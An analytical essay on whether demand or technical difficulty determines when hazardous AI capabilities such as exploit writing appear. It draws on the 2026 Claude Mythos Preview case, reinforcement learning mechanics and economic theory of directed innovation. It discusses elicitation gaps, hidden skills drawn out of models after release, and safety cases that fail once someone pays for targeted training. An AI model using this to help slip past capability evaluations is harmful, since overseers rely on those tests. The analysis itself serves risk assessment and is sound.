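# Does demand or difficulty decide when dangerous AI capabilities appear?

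## The question and how it could be answered

A hazardous capability is a skill of an AI system that would let someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into other people's computers or helping a novice make a pathogen. AI models have some of these skills in 2026 and lack others, and researchers disagree about why. The missing skills may be hard to build, or they may be fairly easy to build but nobody has yet paid to train a model for them. A model's failure on a safety test is reassuring if the skill is hard to build, but if it is fairly easy, the failure is weak evidence about what the model could do after a few weeks of training aimed at that skill.

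A case from the spring of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether demand or difficulty decides when a dangerous capability appears. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested it on flaws that an earlier Anthropic model had found in the Firefox browser. The earlier model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. They wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" the model for this and that the skill came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. Four days later, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren Millidge (2026) suspected,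 without inside information, that this was the first model a company had seriously trained on cyberattacks.

### How a model acquires a skill

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers don't select individual skills at this stage, and material on hacking or virology is included unless they filter it out.

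The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. AI companies buy or build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug. The model edits the code, the grader runs the project's tests, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed.

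Task difficulty limits what a model can learn through RL. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model attempts the same task many times, and the algorithm reinforces or discourages each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If 64 attempts all fail, every score equals the average of 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt succeeds, its score of 1 is about 0.98 above the average of 1/64, so the algorithm reinforces it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Spending money on harder tasks achieves little, although trainers can sometimes get a model started with easier versions of the task or with worked demonstrations.

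Later fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. The company that made the model can do it, and so can anyone else if the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are free to download. Fine-tuning can also require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had generated. Because the stronger model must already exist, this method spreads a skill to other models without advancing the state of the art.

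Targeted training is training, at any stage, on data or tasks chosen to produce one particular skill. Transfer is a gain in one skill that comes from training on another, and it is uneven. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at maths, code and science even when RL used other kinds of task, whereas logic, simulation and work with tables mostly needed their own training. It attributes this to pretraining, which had already supplied deep knowledge of maths, code and science that RL on almost anything helps to bring out. Scores on the harder maths and code tests rose much less. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar split for a small open-weight model, which gained about 20 percentage points on a maths test whichever of four domains it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless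 it trained on those tasks. Hacking is similar to coding, so it is a good candidate for transfer. However, a small model's maths score is weak evidence about a skill like writing browser exploits, and the smaller gains on hard tests are another reason for caution.

The same weights can also do more or less depending on how somebody uses them. A user can write better prompts, give the model a command line, take the best of many answers, or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan and act in steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such methods helped as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. When AISI ran Mythos Preview against simulated computer networks, the model's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the small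 units of text that a model processes. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what a determined user could get from it. This gap can go unnoticed for a while. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes drawn hidden skills out of models long after release.

### Demand, difficulty and the gate

Demand is how much money or effort someone would spend for a skill to exist. Difficulty is how much is required to produce the skill at a given date, including the case where no budget would suffice. If *D* is the most anyone would spend and *C* is the amount required, someone has reason to build the skill on purpose when *D* ≥ *C*. If everyone involved judges *C* correctly, the absence of the skill shows only that *D* < *C*.

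Suppose one skill would cost $50,000 to train and nobody would pay $1,000 for it, while another would cost $10 billion and a government would pay $1 billion. Both skills are missing, and from the outside they look alike. The gate is the factor whose absence keeps a capability from existing, which is a willing payer for the $50,000 skill and an affordable method for the $10 billion one. When what someone would pay (*D*) is close to what training would cost (*C*), a small change in either would be enough to produce the capability, so it makes less sense to name a single gate. *C* also falls as general-purpose models improve, because a better model starts solving tasks on which RL previously had nothing to reinforce.

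"Demand" here covers three things. Some buyers pay for the harm itself, as a ransomware gang does when it wants a break-in, and an army may want a weapon. Many other buyers pay for a useful skill that is also dangerous. Software companies want to find the flaws in their products so that they can fix them, but as OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* points out, a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" can serve a repair or an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model the company's first to be "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities" and gives it 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from its predecessor's 67.4%. In these security puzzles, a solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. The third kind of demand is for general ability, which can transfer to the dangerous skill. Some or all of the gain could be transfer, because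 the new model also went from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line work.

"Demand" can also mean the effort put into applying an existing model to a problem. This effort can look like a new capability even though it doesn't create one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview came out. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search, and Epoch AI leaves open how much of the rise came from a better model.

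An argument about one kind of demand often fails for another. Even if no criminal would finance an RL programme in hacking, a company selling security software has its own reasons to do so.

### Three answers and what they predict

One answer is that difficulty decides when dangerous capabilities appear. On this view, enough people already want the dangerous capabilities that AI still lacks, but these depend on general ability, data or physical experiments that a quick round of training cannot replace.

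Millidge gives the opposite answer, that demand decides when dangerous capabilities appear. He thinks that current models have a lot of spare capacity, and that RL brings rapid gains on almost any task with a reliable grader once a company builds the environments. He considers cyberattacks almost perfectly suited to RL, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. He therefore expected existing open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks within about a year. The economic theory of directed technical change similarly holds that research goes where its expected profit is highest.

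Hazardous skills may also arise as by-products of commercial training. Companies train models to program because customers pay for programming, and that skill transfers to hacking. Nobody has to want the hazardous skill, because most of the training it requires has already been done for another purpose. This is Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

| | (a) Effect of cheap targeted training | (b) Does the skill rise with general ability? | (c) How abrupt is its arrival? | (d) What does a test of an untargeted model tell us? |
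|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty gates** | Small, unless the model is already close | Yes, once general ability is high enough | Gradual, or sudden when the last obstacle falls | A lot: failure means the skill is out of reach for now |
| **Demand gates** | Large | Only loosely; it follows spending on that skill | Sudden, soon after someone pays | Little: the score is a floor |
| **By-product** | Some, but later general models catch up | Yes, and most closely with the related commercial skill | In step with the commercial skill | Much about that model, little about its successor |

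Column (a) offers the cleanest test. A researcher who pays for the training supplies the missing demand without changing the difficulty, so a large gain is strong evidence that a lack of demand was holding the skill back. A small gain is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the skill is difficult or only that the researcher had too little money or too little practice at training models.

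General ability, in column (b), is a less clear guide. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 standard tests rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as maths and coding. These correlations could reflect one general ability, but newer models also beat much older ones on nearly every test, which raises the correlations whatever caused the improvement, and companies invest in many skills at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, in which skills generalise, with a "contingent" one, in which companies get the skills they invest in, and concludes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both. It finds slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's models at the time were built above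 all for coding and were not exceptional at advanced maths.

The sudden appearance of a capability is only weak evidence of what caused it. An exploit is a chain of steps that must all work. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of success. At 80% per step, the chain works about 1% of the time, and at 95% it works 36% of the time. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore produce a sudden jump in successful exploits without a breakthrough or a new customer. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit writing, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A jump of that size is consistent with any of the three answers.

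Column (d) shows the practical consequences of the disagreement. Developers support a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), such arguments often assume that a model which does not show a skill in tests probably cannot do harm with it, and that evaluators will see warning signs before the dangerous version appears. Both assumptions are reasonable if difficulty decides when capabilities appear, but if demand decides, they hold only until somebody pays to develop the capability.

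The answers can also be true at different times, so the question has to specify a date as well as a skill. General training may raise a model's success rate on a hazardous task from zero to a few per cent. Targeted RL can then begin to work, and how far the skill improves depends on spending. Millidge's account follows this sequence, since he thinks that skill at ordinary programming gave the model enough early successes for RL on attacks to start working.

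Evidence from outside AI helps when it separates demand from difficulty. A change in the number of patients with a disease changes the demand for a drug without making the chemistry any easier. Weapons programmes can help show the role of difficulty, because a lack of demand is a poor explanation when a government spent heavily for years and still failed.

### Why the gate may differ between domains

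Part of a task's difficulty is how easily a grader can check success, which varies enormously. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno attributes the speed of AI progress in hacking to two things: the work happens entirely on computers, and AI training favours skills that are easy to validate. Demand or transfer could plausibly decide when dangerous hacking capabilities appear, because there are few other obstacles.

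Testing biological designs requires materials and laboratories. CSIS describes a project in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and found that 16 worked. A simulated workplace could not have shown which ones worked. Each round of laboratory feedback takes time and money that a software test does not, so the same budget pays for far less trial-and-error training targeted at biology.

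In biology, too, AI can have a relevant skill without harm following. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether participants completed the work. The absence of attacks is therefore poor evidence that AI lacks the skill, since attackers may lack something else.

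Surveillance is probably the easiest dangerous capability to sell. Governments pay for it openly, and many of the abilities it needs, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, are also sold as ordinary products. The main limit may often be access to cameras and records, which more model training can't provide.

In image generation, the useful and dangerous capabilities are almost the same. A system that can make a photorealistic picture of a person needs little more to make a damaging fake of a particular person, so most of the difficulty of making the fake is gone once a good commercial image generator exists. A company can train its own generator to refuse such requests, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and nobody can recall those models after release.

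## What economic theory says about the direction of invention

Since the 1930s, economists have tried to explain why inventors solve some problems and leave others alone. In their main theory, directed technical change, expected profit guides research. Profit depends on what buyers will pay and what the research costs, so economists can use the theory to state exactly the question of whether demand or difficulty decides when dangerous AI capabilities appear, but they need data to answer it.

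### From input prices to market size

Economists call invention that responds to prices, market size or need induced innovation. The British economist John Hicks gave an early version of the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms look for inventions that use less of it, so rising wages encourage labour-saving machines. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, so a dollar saved on steel is as good as a dollar saved on wages. The objection was hard to answer because Hicks had no model of what an inventor earns or spends.

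Jacob Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, looked at the size of the market instead. He compared about a century of American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Schmookler used the timing to check whether new inventions had caused the investment. Patents usually turned up or down one to three years after investment did, but the Patent Office took a year or two to grant them, so inventing and investing rose and fell at roughly the same time. He therefore thought it improbable that the inventions had caused the swings in investment.

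Schmookler found no obvious case in which a scientific discovery triggered an important invention in railroads, farming, paper making or oil refining. He did grant science a "permissive role", especially in refining and paper making, where many inventions depended on chemistry. His railroad history also makes it harder to separate demand from technology, since demand for railroad inventions declined after about 1910 because of cars and trucks, which were inventions themselves.

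Jacob Schmookler stated his theory most fully in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). According to F. M. Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), it has two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because success pays better there and partly because more talented people encounter its problems. In a sample of up to 23 industries, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents on the equipment those industries used.

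### Acemoglu's model

Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, put Hicks's prices and Schmookler's markets into one model. The economy has two sectors. One uses an input called L, which could be unskilled labour, and the other an input called Z, which could be skilled labour, capital or land. Inventors design machines that work only with L or only with Z, and each inventor has a monopoly on the design. The profit on a design, π, is proportional to the quantity of the input it works with, multiplied by *p*^(1/β). Here *p* is the price of the sector's output, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the sector's revenue that goes to the input and not to the machines. Dividing one sector's profit by the other's gives

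π_Z / π_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

The part with prices is the price effect. Firms will pay more for a machine if its output sells for more, and because 1/β is greater than 1, profit rises by a larger percentage than the price. Z/L is the market size effect, because an inventor can sell more copies of a machine for skilled workers when there are more of those workers. If we apply this loosely to AI, the price effect makes a substitute for an expert who can write exploits valuable, since such experts are few and expensive, and the market size effect gives a coding assistant many users, since ordinary programmers are numerous.

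When Z increases, the two effects oppose each other. Z machines have more users, but the sector also produces more, so the price of its output falls. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the economy replaces one input with the other. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of Z leads firms to use about 2 per cent less of it relative to L. If existing technology stays the same, relative profit is proportional to (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ). The table shows what happens when Z doubles and L stays the same.

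| σ | Market size effect | Price effect | Relative profit from inventing for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

When σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger and inventors develop technology for the scarce input, much as Hicks expected. They develop it for the abundant input when σ is above 1, because the market size effect is then stronger.

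An inventor also has to consider what the research costs. Acemoglu writes η for the number of new designs that a unit of research spending yields, and it can differ between sectors. A dollar of research therefore earns η_Z π_Z in one sector and η_L π_L in the other. If the Z sector pays better, researchers move there. Their new machines increase its output and lower its price, which reduces π_Z until

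η_Z π_Z = η_L π_L

In this equation, π is demand and η is the inverse of difficulty. If a design costs $50,000, η is 1/50,000 of a design per dollar. If π is the profit over the design's whole life, an inventor breaks even when η × π = 1, that is, when the most anyone would spend (*D*) equals the amount required (*C*).

Because the two multiply, doubling the cost of a skill discourages its development as much as halving the demand. If either number is zero, the other is irrelevant, because no market is large enough to pay for research that cannot succeed, and an easy invention that nobody wants earns nothing. Neither demand nor difficulty matters more in general, much as neither length nor width matters more to the area of a field. But if one varies more across skills, it tells you more about which skills get developed. Suppose the costs of twenty AI skills range from $10,000 to $1 billion,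 while the most anyone would pay for each ranges only from $100,000 to $1 million. Someone who knew just the costs could say fairly accurately which of the skills exist. If the ranges were swapped, knowing the demand would be much more useful.

Whether demand or cost matters more can depend on the comparison. Demand may vary more than cost across many skills at one date, but less than cost for one skill followed over five years. The two can also move together, for instance if companies notice and want a skill only once it looks cheap to develop, and then their effects can't be cleanly separated.

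In the long run, the model's ratio of Z technology to L technology is proportional to (η_Z/η_L)^σ × (Z/L)^(σ−1). If σ is 2, making Z research ten times easier relative to L research raises this ratio a hundredfold, while a tenfold increase in the relative supply of Z raises it only tenfold. The greater effect of difficulty follows from the form of the equations, and the comparison holds buyers' tastes constant. It is not evidence about whether difficulty or demand varies more in the world.

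### The dispute over demand-pull

By the 1970s a number of studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand governs innovation, a position called demand-pull. David Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged their findings seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. Much of their criticism concerned the word "demand". Economists use it to mean how much people would buy at each price, but the studies used it so broadly that it included influences other than demand and came close to meaning need. People needed a cure for tuberculosis for centuries before anyone could supply one, and poor people need many things that no company expects to sell them.

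Mowery and Rosenberg criticised the studies for selecting successful products. Any product that sells has met some need, so a researcher who looks only at successes will nearly always find that they met one. Mowery and Rosenberg also criticised the studies for leaving out basic research and for treating the spread of an invention as the invention itself. They accepted that demand is necessary, but objected to calling it sufficient and neglecting what science and engineering made possible at the time.

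To test whether demand explains when an AI skill appears, a researcher has to measure what somebody was willing to spend on it, preferably before it appeared. Pointing to people who wanted exploits once a model can write them would be the same mistake, because many people also want skills that no model has.

Defenders of demand-pull can reply that the complaint about definitions doesn't apply to Schmookler. He measured demand by investment, which is money that industries actually spent, and he studied industries rather than firms. The charge that he neglected technical opportunity is more serious, and Scherer tested it. His team sorted 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations by the industry that made each invention and, where possible, the industries that would use it. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment explained 54 per cent of the variation in patents on equipment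 that an industry used. Demand still mattered, but much less than in Schmookler's smaller sample. For inventions in industrial materials, the measures of demand explained only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation.

Scherer then looked at the industries that inventions came from. An industry's sales explained 24 per cent of the variation in its patents. Before running any analysis, he had sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich he judged their scientific and technical knowledge to be. When he let the effect of sales differ between the groups, the figure rose to 81 per cent. By his estimates, an additional million dollars of sales went with about eight times as many additional patents in electronics as in mechanical industries. Some industries patent more readily than others, but he got very similar results with research spending in place of patents. In Acemoglu's terms, η seems to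 have differed greatly between fields. The increase from 24 to 81 per cent can't be attributed to opportunity alone, however, because Scherer's equation combines the effects of sales and opportunity.

Schmookler anticipated part of this. He agreed that industries such as chemicals and electronics have an advantage in inventing, but thought that their knowledge was adaptable and that demand determined how they used it. Something similar may be true of AI companies. If their training methods work on almost any task with a grader, as Millidge believes, the companies' knowledge explains why they rather than others produce new skills, while customers determine which skills they produce. If the methods work only on some tasks, technical opportunity also determines which skills appear.

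Later work hasn't settled whether demand or technological opportunity matters more. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reports that studies of single firms and projects tend to favour market pull. One would expect that result whichever side was right, because a project usually gets a budget only after somebody has judged it feasible, so the sample leaves out ideas that looked infeasible. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) tracked sales and patent citations among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. New inventions in one industry were followed by more invention and market growth in the industries that built on its patents. Hötte found no evidence that demand drove either. However, she measured demand by the growth of actual markets, which misses markets that inventors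 expect but that don't exist yet. She also reports earlier work on the business cycle in which output did drive innovation. Demand may also be better at encouraging improvements than breakthroughs. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) found that filings of the most cited wind-power patents fell steeply just as a multi-billion-dollar market was opening.

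Demand-pull faded as a separate school. *Pushes and Pulls* (2013) traces how economists absorbed it into models with several causes. Acemoglu's equation, which includes both demand and research productivity, can be seen as one result.

### Why past research makes some directions cheaper

So far η has been fixed. In practice, research leaves behind instruments, data, trained people and half-solved problems, which make the next project in the same field cheaper. Economists call this path dependence, because the direction of research today depends on the directions researchers took earlier.

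Acemoglu's paper has a version of the model for this. Let N_Z and N_L be the stocks of earlier designs in the two sectors, and let δ, between 0 and 1, measure how far research benefits from earlier work in its own sector more than from work in the other. The condition for dividing research between the sectors becomes

η_Z N_Z^δ π_Z = η_L N_L^δ π_L

If δ is zero, the earlier condition applies. A larger δ gives the sector that is ahead an advantage in research, but its growing output also lowers its price, which works against that advantage. When δ × σ is greater than 1, the research advantage outweighs the price effect. A small lead then grows until all research goes to the sector that happened to start ahead, even if the other would have been just as good.

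There is evidence of such persistence. In Hötte's data, industries that had patented more went on to patent more at an increasing rate, which she reads as increasing returns to innovation. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found path dependence in car makers' choice between combustion engines and cleaner ones, arising from both the firm's own past inventions and those of others. A temporary push can be enough to redirect invention if the new direction gets far enough ahead. *Power Couple?* (2026) describes a well-known 2012 climate model by Acemoglu and co-authors in which policy redirects research towards clean technology and the research stays there after the policy is relaxed.

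Because of path dependence, past demand affects how difficult an AI capability is to add now. If hacking looks fairly easy to add in 2026, that is partly because customers spent years paying for programming, which left AI companies with graders and software environments they can reuse. One can treat difficulty as given over a few months, but over ten years much of it results from what people chose to pay for.

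### One training run, many skills

Economists have rarely applied this theory to individual AI capabilities. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises work by Acemoglu and others on whether the industry's incentives favour replacing workers over helping them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists directed technical change among the extensions still to be made to its model. The two adaptations below, joint production and a threshold rule, are therefore simple illustrations for dangerous capabilities, not published results.

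In Acemoglu's model, every design has its own inventor and its own market. AI training is more like keeping sheep, where a farmer who wants wool also gets meat. Economists call this joint production. Suppose a training run costs *F* and produces several skills, for which buyers would pay W₁, W₂ and so on. The company goes ahead if the whole bundle pays:

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ ≥ F

A hazardous skill in the bundle can have a payment of zero and still arrive on the day the bundle becomes profitable.

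This assumes that the mix of skills is fixed. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, also assume that an AI tool produces tasks in fixed proportions. They study when a worker adopts such a tool, and leave aside how training data and market incentives might change the mix. A developer can change it, for example by filtering virology material out of the training data. But filtering costs money and may weaken skills that customers want, so the company has a financial reason to filter only if the harm would cost it more than filtering would, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Harm to strangers doesn't reduce π unless somebody makes the company pay for it. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, gives rough estimates indicating that such unpriced effects, together with differences in profit margins, substantially distort the direction of research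 in energy, health care and industrial automation.

Commercial training usually covers part of the cost of a hazardous skill through transfer. Let τ be the share it covers and *C* the cost of developing the skill from scratch. Whoever wants the skill has to pay only the remainder, (1 − τ) × *C*. If *C* is $1 million and τ is 95 per cent, the remainder is $50,000, which many more buyers can afford. Weak demand can then be enough, and the size of τ matters more than the number of people who want the harm. Eric Donald (2023) reaches a related result for clean energy in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*. How far and how fast research changes direction there depends partly on the network of knowledge spillovers between technologies. For AI, τ has to be measured, and it probably differs a lot between pairs of skills.

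### A threshold rule for arrival dates

The condition that somebody builds a skill when demand covers its cost becomes a forecast once the cost is falling. Suppose a funder will pay *W* for a skill that would cost C₀ today, and the cost falls at a constant rate *g*. After *t* years it is C₀e^(−gt). The funder builds the skill at time *T*, when the cost has come down to *W*:

C₀e^(−gT) = W

Dividing both sides by C₀ and taking natural logarithms gives −gT = ln(W/C₀), and therefore

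T = ln(C₀/W) / g

If *W* is already as large as C₀, the wait is zero. If the skill costs 100 times what anyone would pay and the cost halves every year, the wait is about 6.6 years.

The date depends on the logarithm of demand, so a large change in demand can have a modest effect on it. Doubling demand, *W*, brings the skill forward by exactly the time in which its cost halves, whether the skill was two years away or twenty. Doubling the rate of progress, *g*, cuts the whole wait in half. So when a skill costs more than four times what anyone would pay, doubling *g* brings it forward by more than doubling *W* does. But *W* can easily differ a thousandfold between two skills, and *g* probably cannot.

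A patient funder may also wait longer than the rule predicts, because the cost keeps falling. If the funder has no rivals and discounts the future at a rate *r*, and the cost falls at a rate *g*, the best time to build is when the cost has dropped to *r*/(*r* + *g*) of the skill's value, *W*. With *r* at 10 per cent and *g* at 70 per cent, that is one eighth of *W*. Competition shortens the wait, since a rival may build it first.

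The rule breaks down when no budget can buy the skill yet. C₀ is then undefined, as with a task on which every RL attempt fails. The rule applies only once some advance makes the task possible, and a smooth rate of decline can't be used to predict when that will happen. Even ordinary technologies often improve in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined catalogues of electronic components and found that 78 per cent of episodes of substantial improvement lasted a single year. Across 204 capabilities, information about the products on sale and the competition among manufacturers didn't improve forecasts of the next advance. Those indicators are only indirect signs of demand, but the result is a reason not to treat *T* as very precise.

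Long build times cause a different error. If a project takes *b* years and the funder starts once the current cost is affordable, the skill arrives at about *T* + *b*. A funder who foresees the delay may start early and pay more. The delay hardly matters for a fine-tuning run of a few days, but it could be most of the wait for a skill that depends on years of laboratory results.

Possible funders differ in *W* and often in cost, since a company with a strong model needs less additional training than a newcomer. If they act separately, the skill arrives when the first of them reaches the threshold, so the date depends on the most willing or most capable funder rather than the average one. If they can share the result, their payments add up and the skill arrives sooner, but each may hold back in the hope that another will pay.

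Finally, *W* may rise because the skill is becoming visible. Hötte notes that market needs can arise in response to innovation, and a demonstration that only half works may persuade buyers who had never considered the purchase. If *W* grows at a steady rate *h*, the formula becomes T = ln(C₀/W) / (g + h), where *W* is today's willingness to pay. A sudden rise is harder to handle. Suppose a company's general-purpose model unexpectedly finds a few serious software flaws, and security firms then offer ten times as much for a model that finds more. That money would lead to the later discoveries, but it would be offered only because falling difficulty had made the first ones possible.

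## How invention responded to demand in medicine, energy and war

To separate demand from difficulty, economists look for natural experiments, in which events outside the laboratory changed what buyers would pay but not the science. They use these to estimate the elasticity of innovation, the percentage change in innovation that follows a 1 per cent change in market size or price. The most precise estimates come from medicine and energy. Wars and epidemics change demand far more, but they also change many other things.

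### New drugs and ageing customers

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers to study whether demand affects the invention of drugs. As this large generation reached middle age, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew. They divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the 1990s to measure how spending on each varied with age. They held that pattern fixed, so a category's potential market could grow only if the age groups that used it grew in number or income. Then they counted the drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000.

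Acemoglu and Linn estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the potential market for drugs led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 6 per cent. The number of drugs with a new active ingredient rose by about 3.5 per cent, and seemed to respond most to the size of the market five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, they infer that companies start work 10 to 20 years before the market grows. But without antibiotics, the estimate for all non-generic drugs falls to 1.7 per cent and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

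In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller elasticity of 0.23. They used drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate what a new drug earns over its life. Because a good drug itself increases sales, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, deaths from the disease and national income. They estimated that companies bring out one more drug for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. They consider this plausible because developing a drug costs about $800 million to $1 billion and roughly half of revenue goes on production and marketing.

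Much of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from different definitions of a market. Acemoglu and Linn measured the growth that population and income alone would have caused. Actual drug use grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of that potential growth, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual use, an elasticity of about 1. This conversion is rough, partly because the new drugs may themselves have increased use, but it reduces the disagreement from a factor of 17 to about 4.

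Rising difficulty may explain some of the remaining difference. Dubois and colleagues describe a model in which rival drugs share a market. In that model, an elasticity below 1 with respect to revenue means that bringing out a drug costs more in a larger market, perhaps because trials become more expensive or because companies have used up the easy ideas. Acemoglu and Linn assumed instead that a dollar of research always yields the same number of new drugs. The two studies also cover different countries and periods, and Dubois and colleagues admit it is hard to know how much the differences in method matter. The estimate of 4 is the outlier, since most of the earlier estimates for new drugs that they reviewed were near 0.5.

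Demand can also move research between diseases without adding much to the total. Acemoglu and Linn's main estimates exclude any change that affected all drug categories in the same period. When they included those changes, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 0.22. Other things also changed over those thirty years, so 0.22 isn't a clean estimate of the effect on total research, but it suggests that the larger number mostly reflects research moving between categories.

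### How early in research demand has an effect

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that suddenly made some vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. The policies were meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign that new technology had prompted them. She compared the six affected diseases with up to 26 others from 1983 to 1999.

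From about a year after a policy began, companies started 1.2 to 1.3 more clinical trials per disease each year, on a base of about 0.5. Approvals rose too, but only after seven years or more. Finkelstein credits the Medicare policy with a nasal flu vaccine approved in 2003, which was 85 per cent effective in healthy adults, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier vaccine.

She found no detectable increase in animal tests or patent applications, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. Companies could hardly have invented new vaccines within a year, so she concluded that they already had feasible candidates "on the shelf". People in the industry told her that companies routinely shelved vaccine projects after animal tests if there was no market for them. Almost all of the additional trials in the first three years came from companies that already sold a vaccine. Demand determined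 whether these candidates entered clinical trials. Her finding of no effect on earlier research is less certain, because her data on animal tests and patents were much poorer than her data on clinical trials.

A larger change in demand came in 2006 with Medicare Part D, which subsidised prescription drugs for older and disabled Americans. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* found more research in the drug classes that Medicare patients used most. However, *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, 2014) found that most of the additional biotechnology products were for diseases that already had several treatments. The same researchers' *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?* (2022) counted how often earlier projects had used each drug's scientific approach, and found that the increase was mostly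 in familiar approaches. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no causal effect of Part D on biomedical research in the following decade. A decade may be too short for basic science to respond, and governments fund much of that science for reasons other than drug sales. Still, the results fit Finkelstein's finding that demand mainly affects the last stages of development.

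### Fuel prices, cotton and changing subject

When energy becomes expensive, buyers will pay more for inventions that save it. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes both oil shocks. Popp measured the quality of existing knowledge by how often later patents cited earlier ones. Higher prices and better existing knowledge both led to more patents, so his study is one of the few that measure both demand and something close to difficulty.

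Car makers sell in several countries with different fuel prices, so Aghion, Hémous and colleagues could calculate a separate fuel price for each company (Hémous 2024, *Green Innovation*). They found that companies whose customers paid more for fuel, including tax, switched from combustion engines to electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with a lag of about two years.

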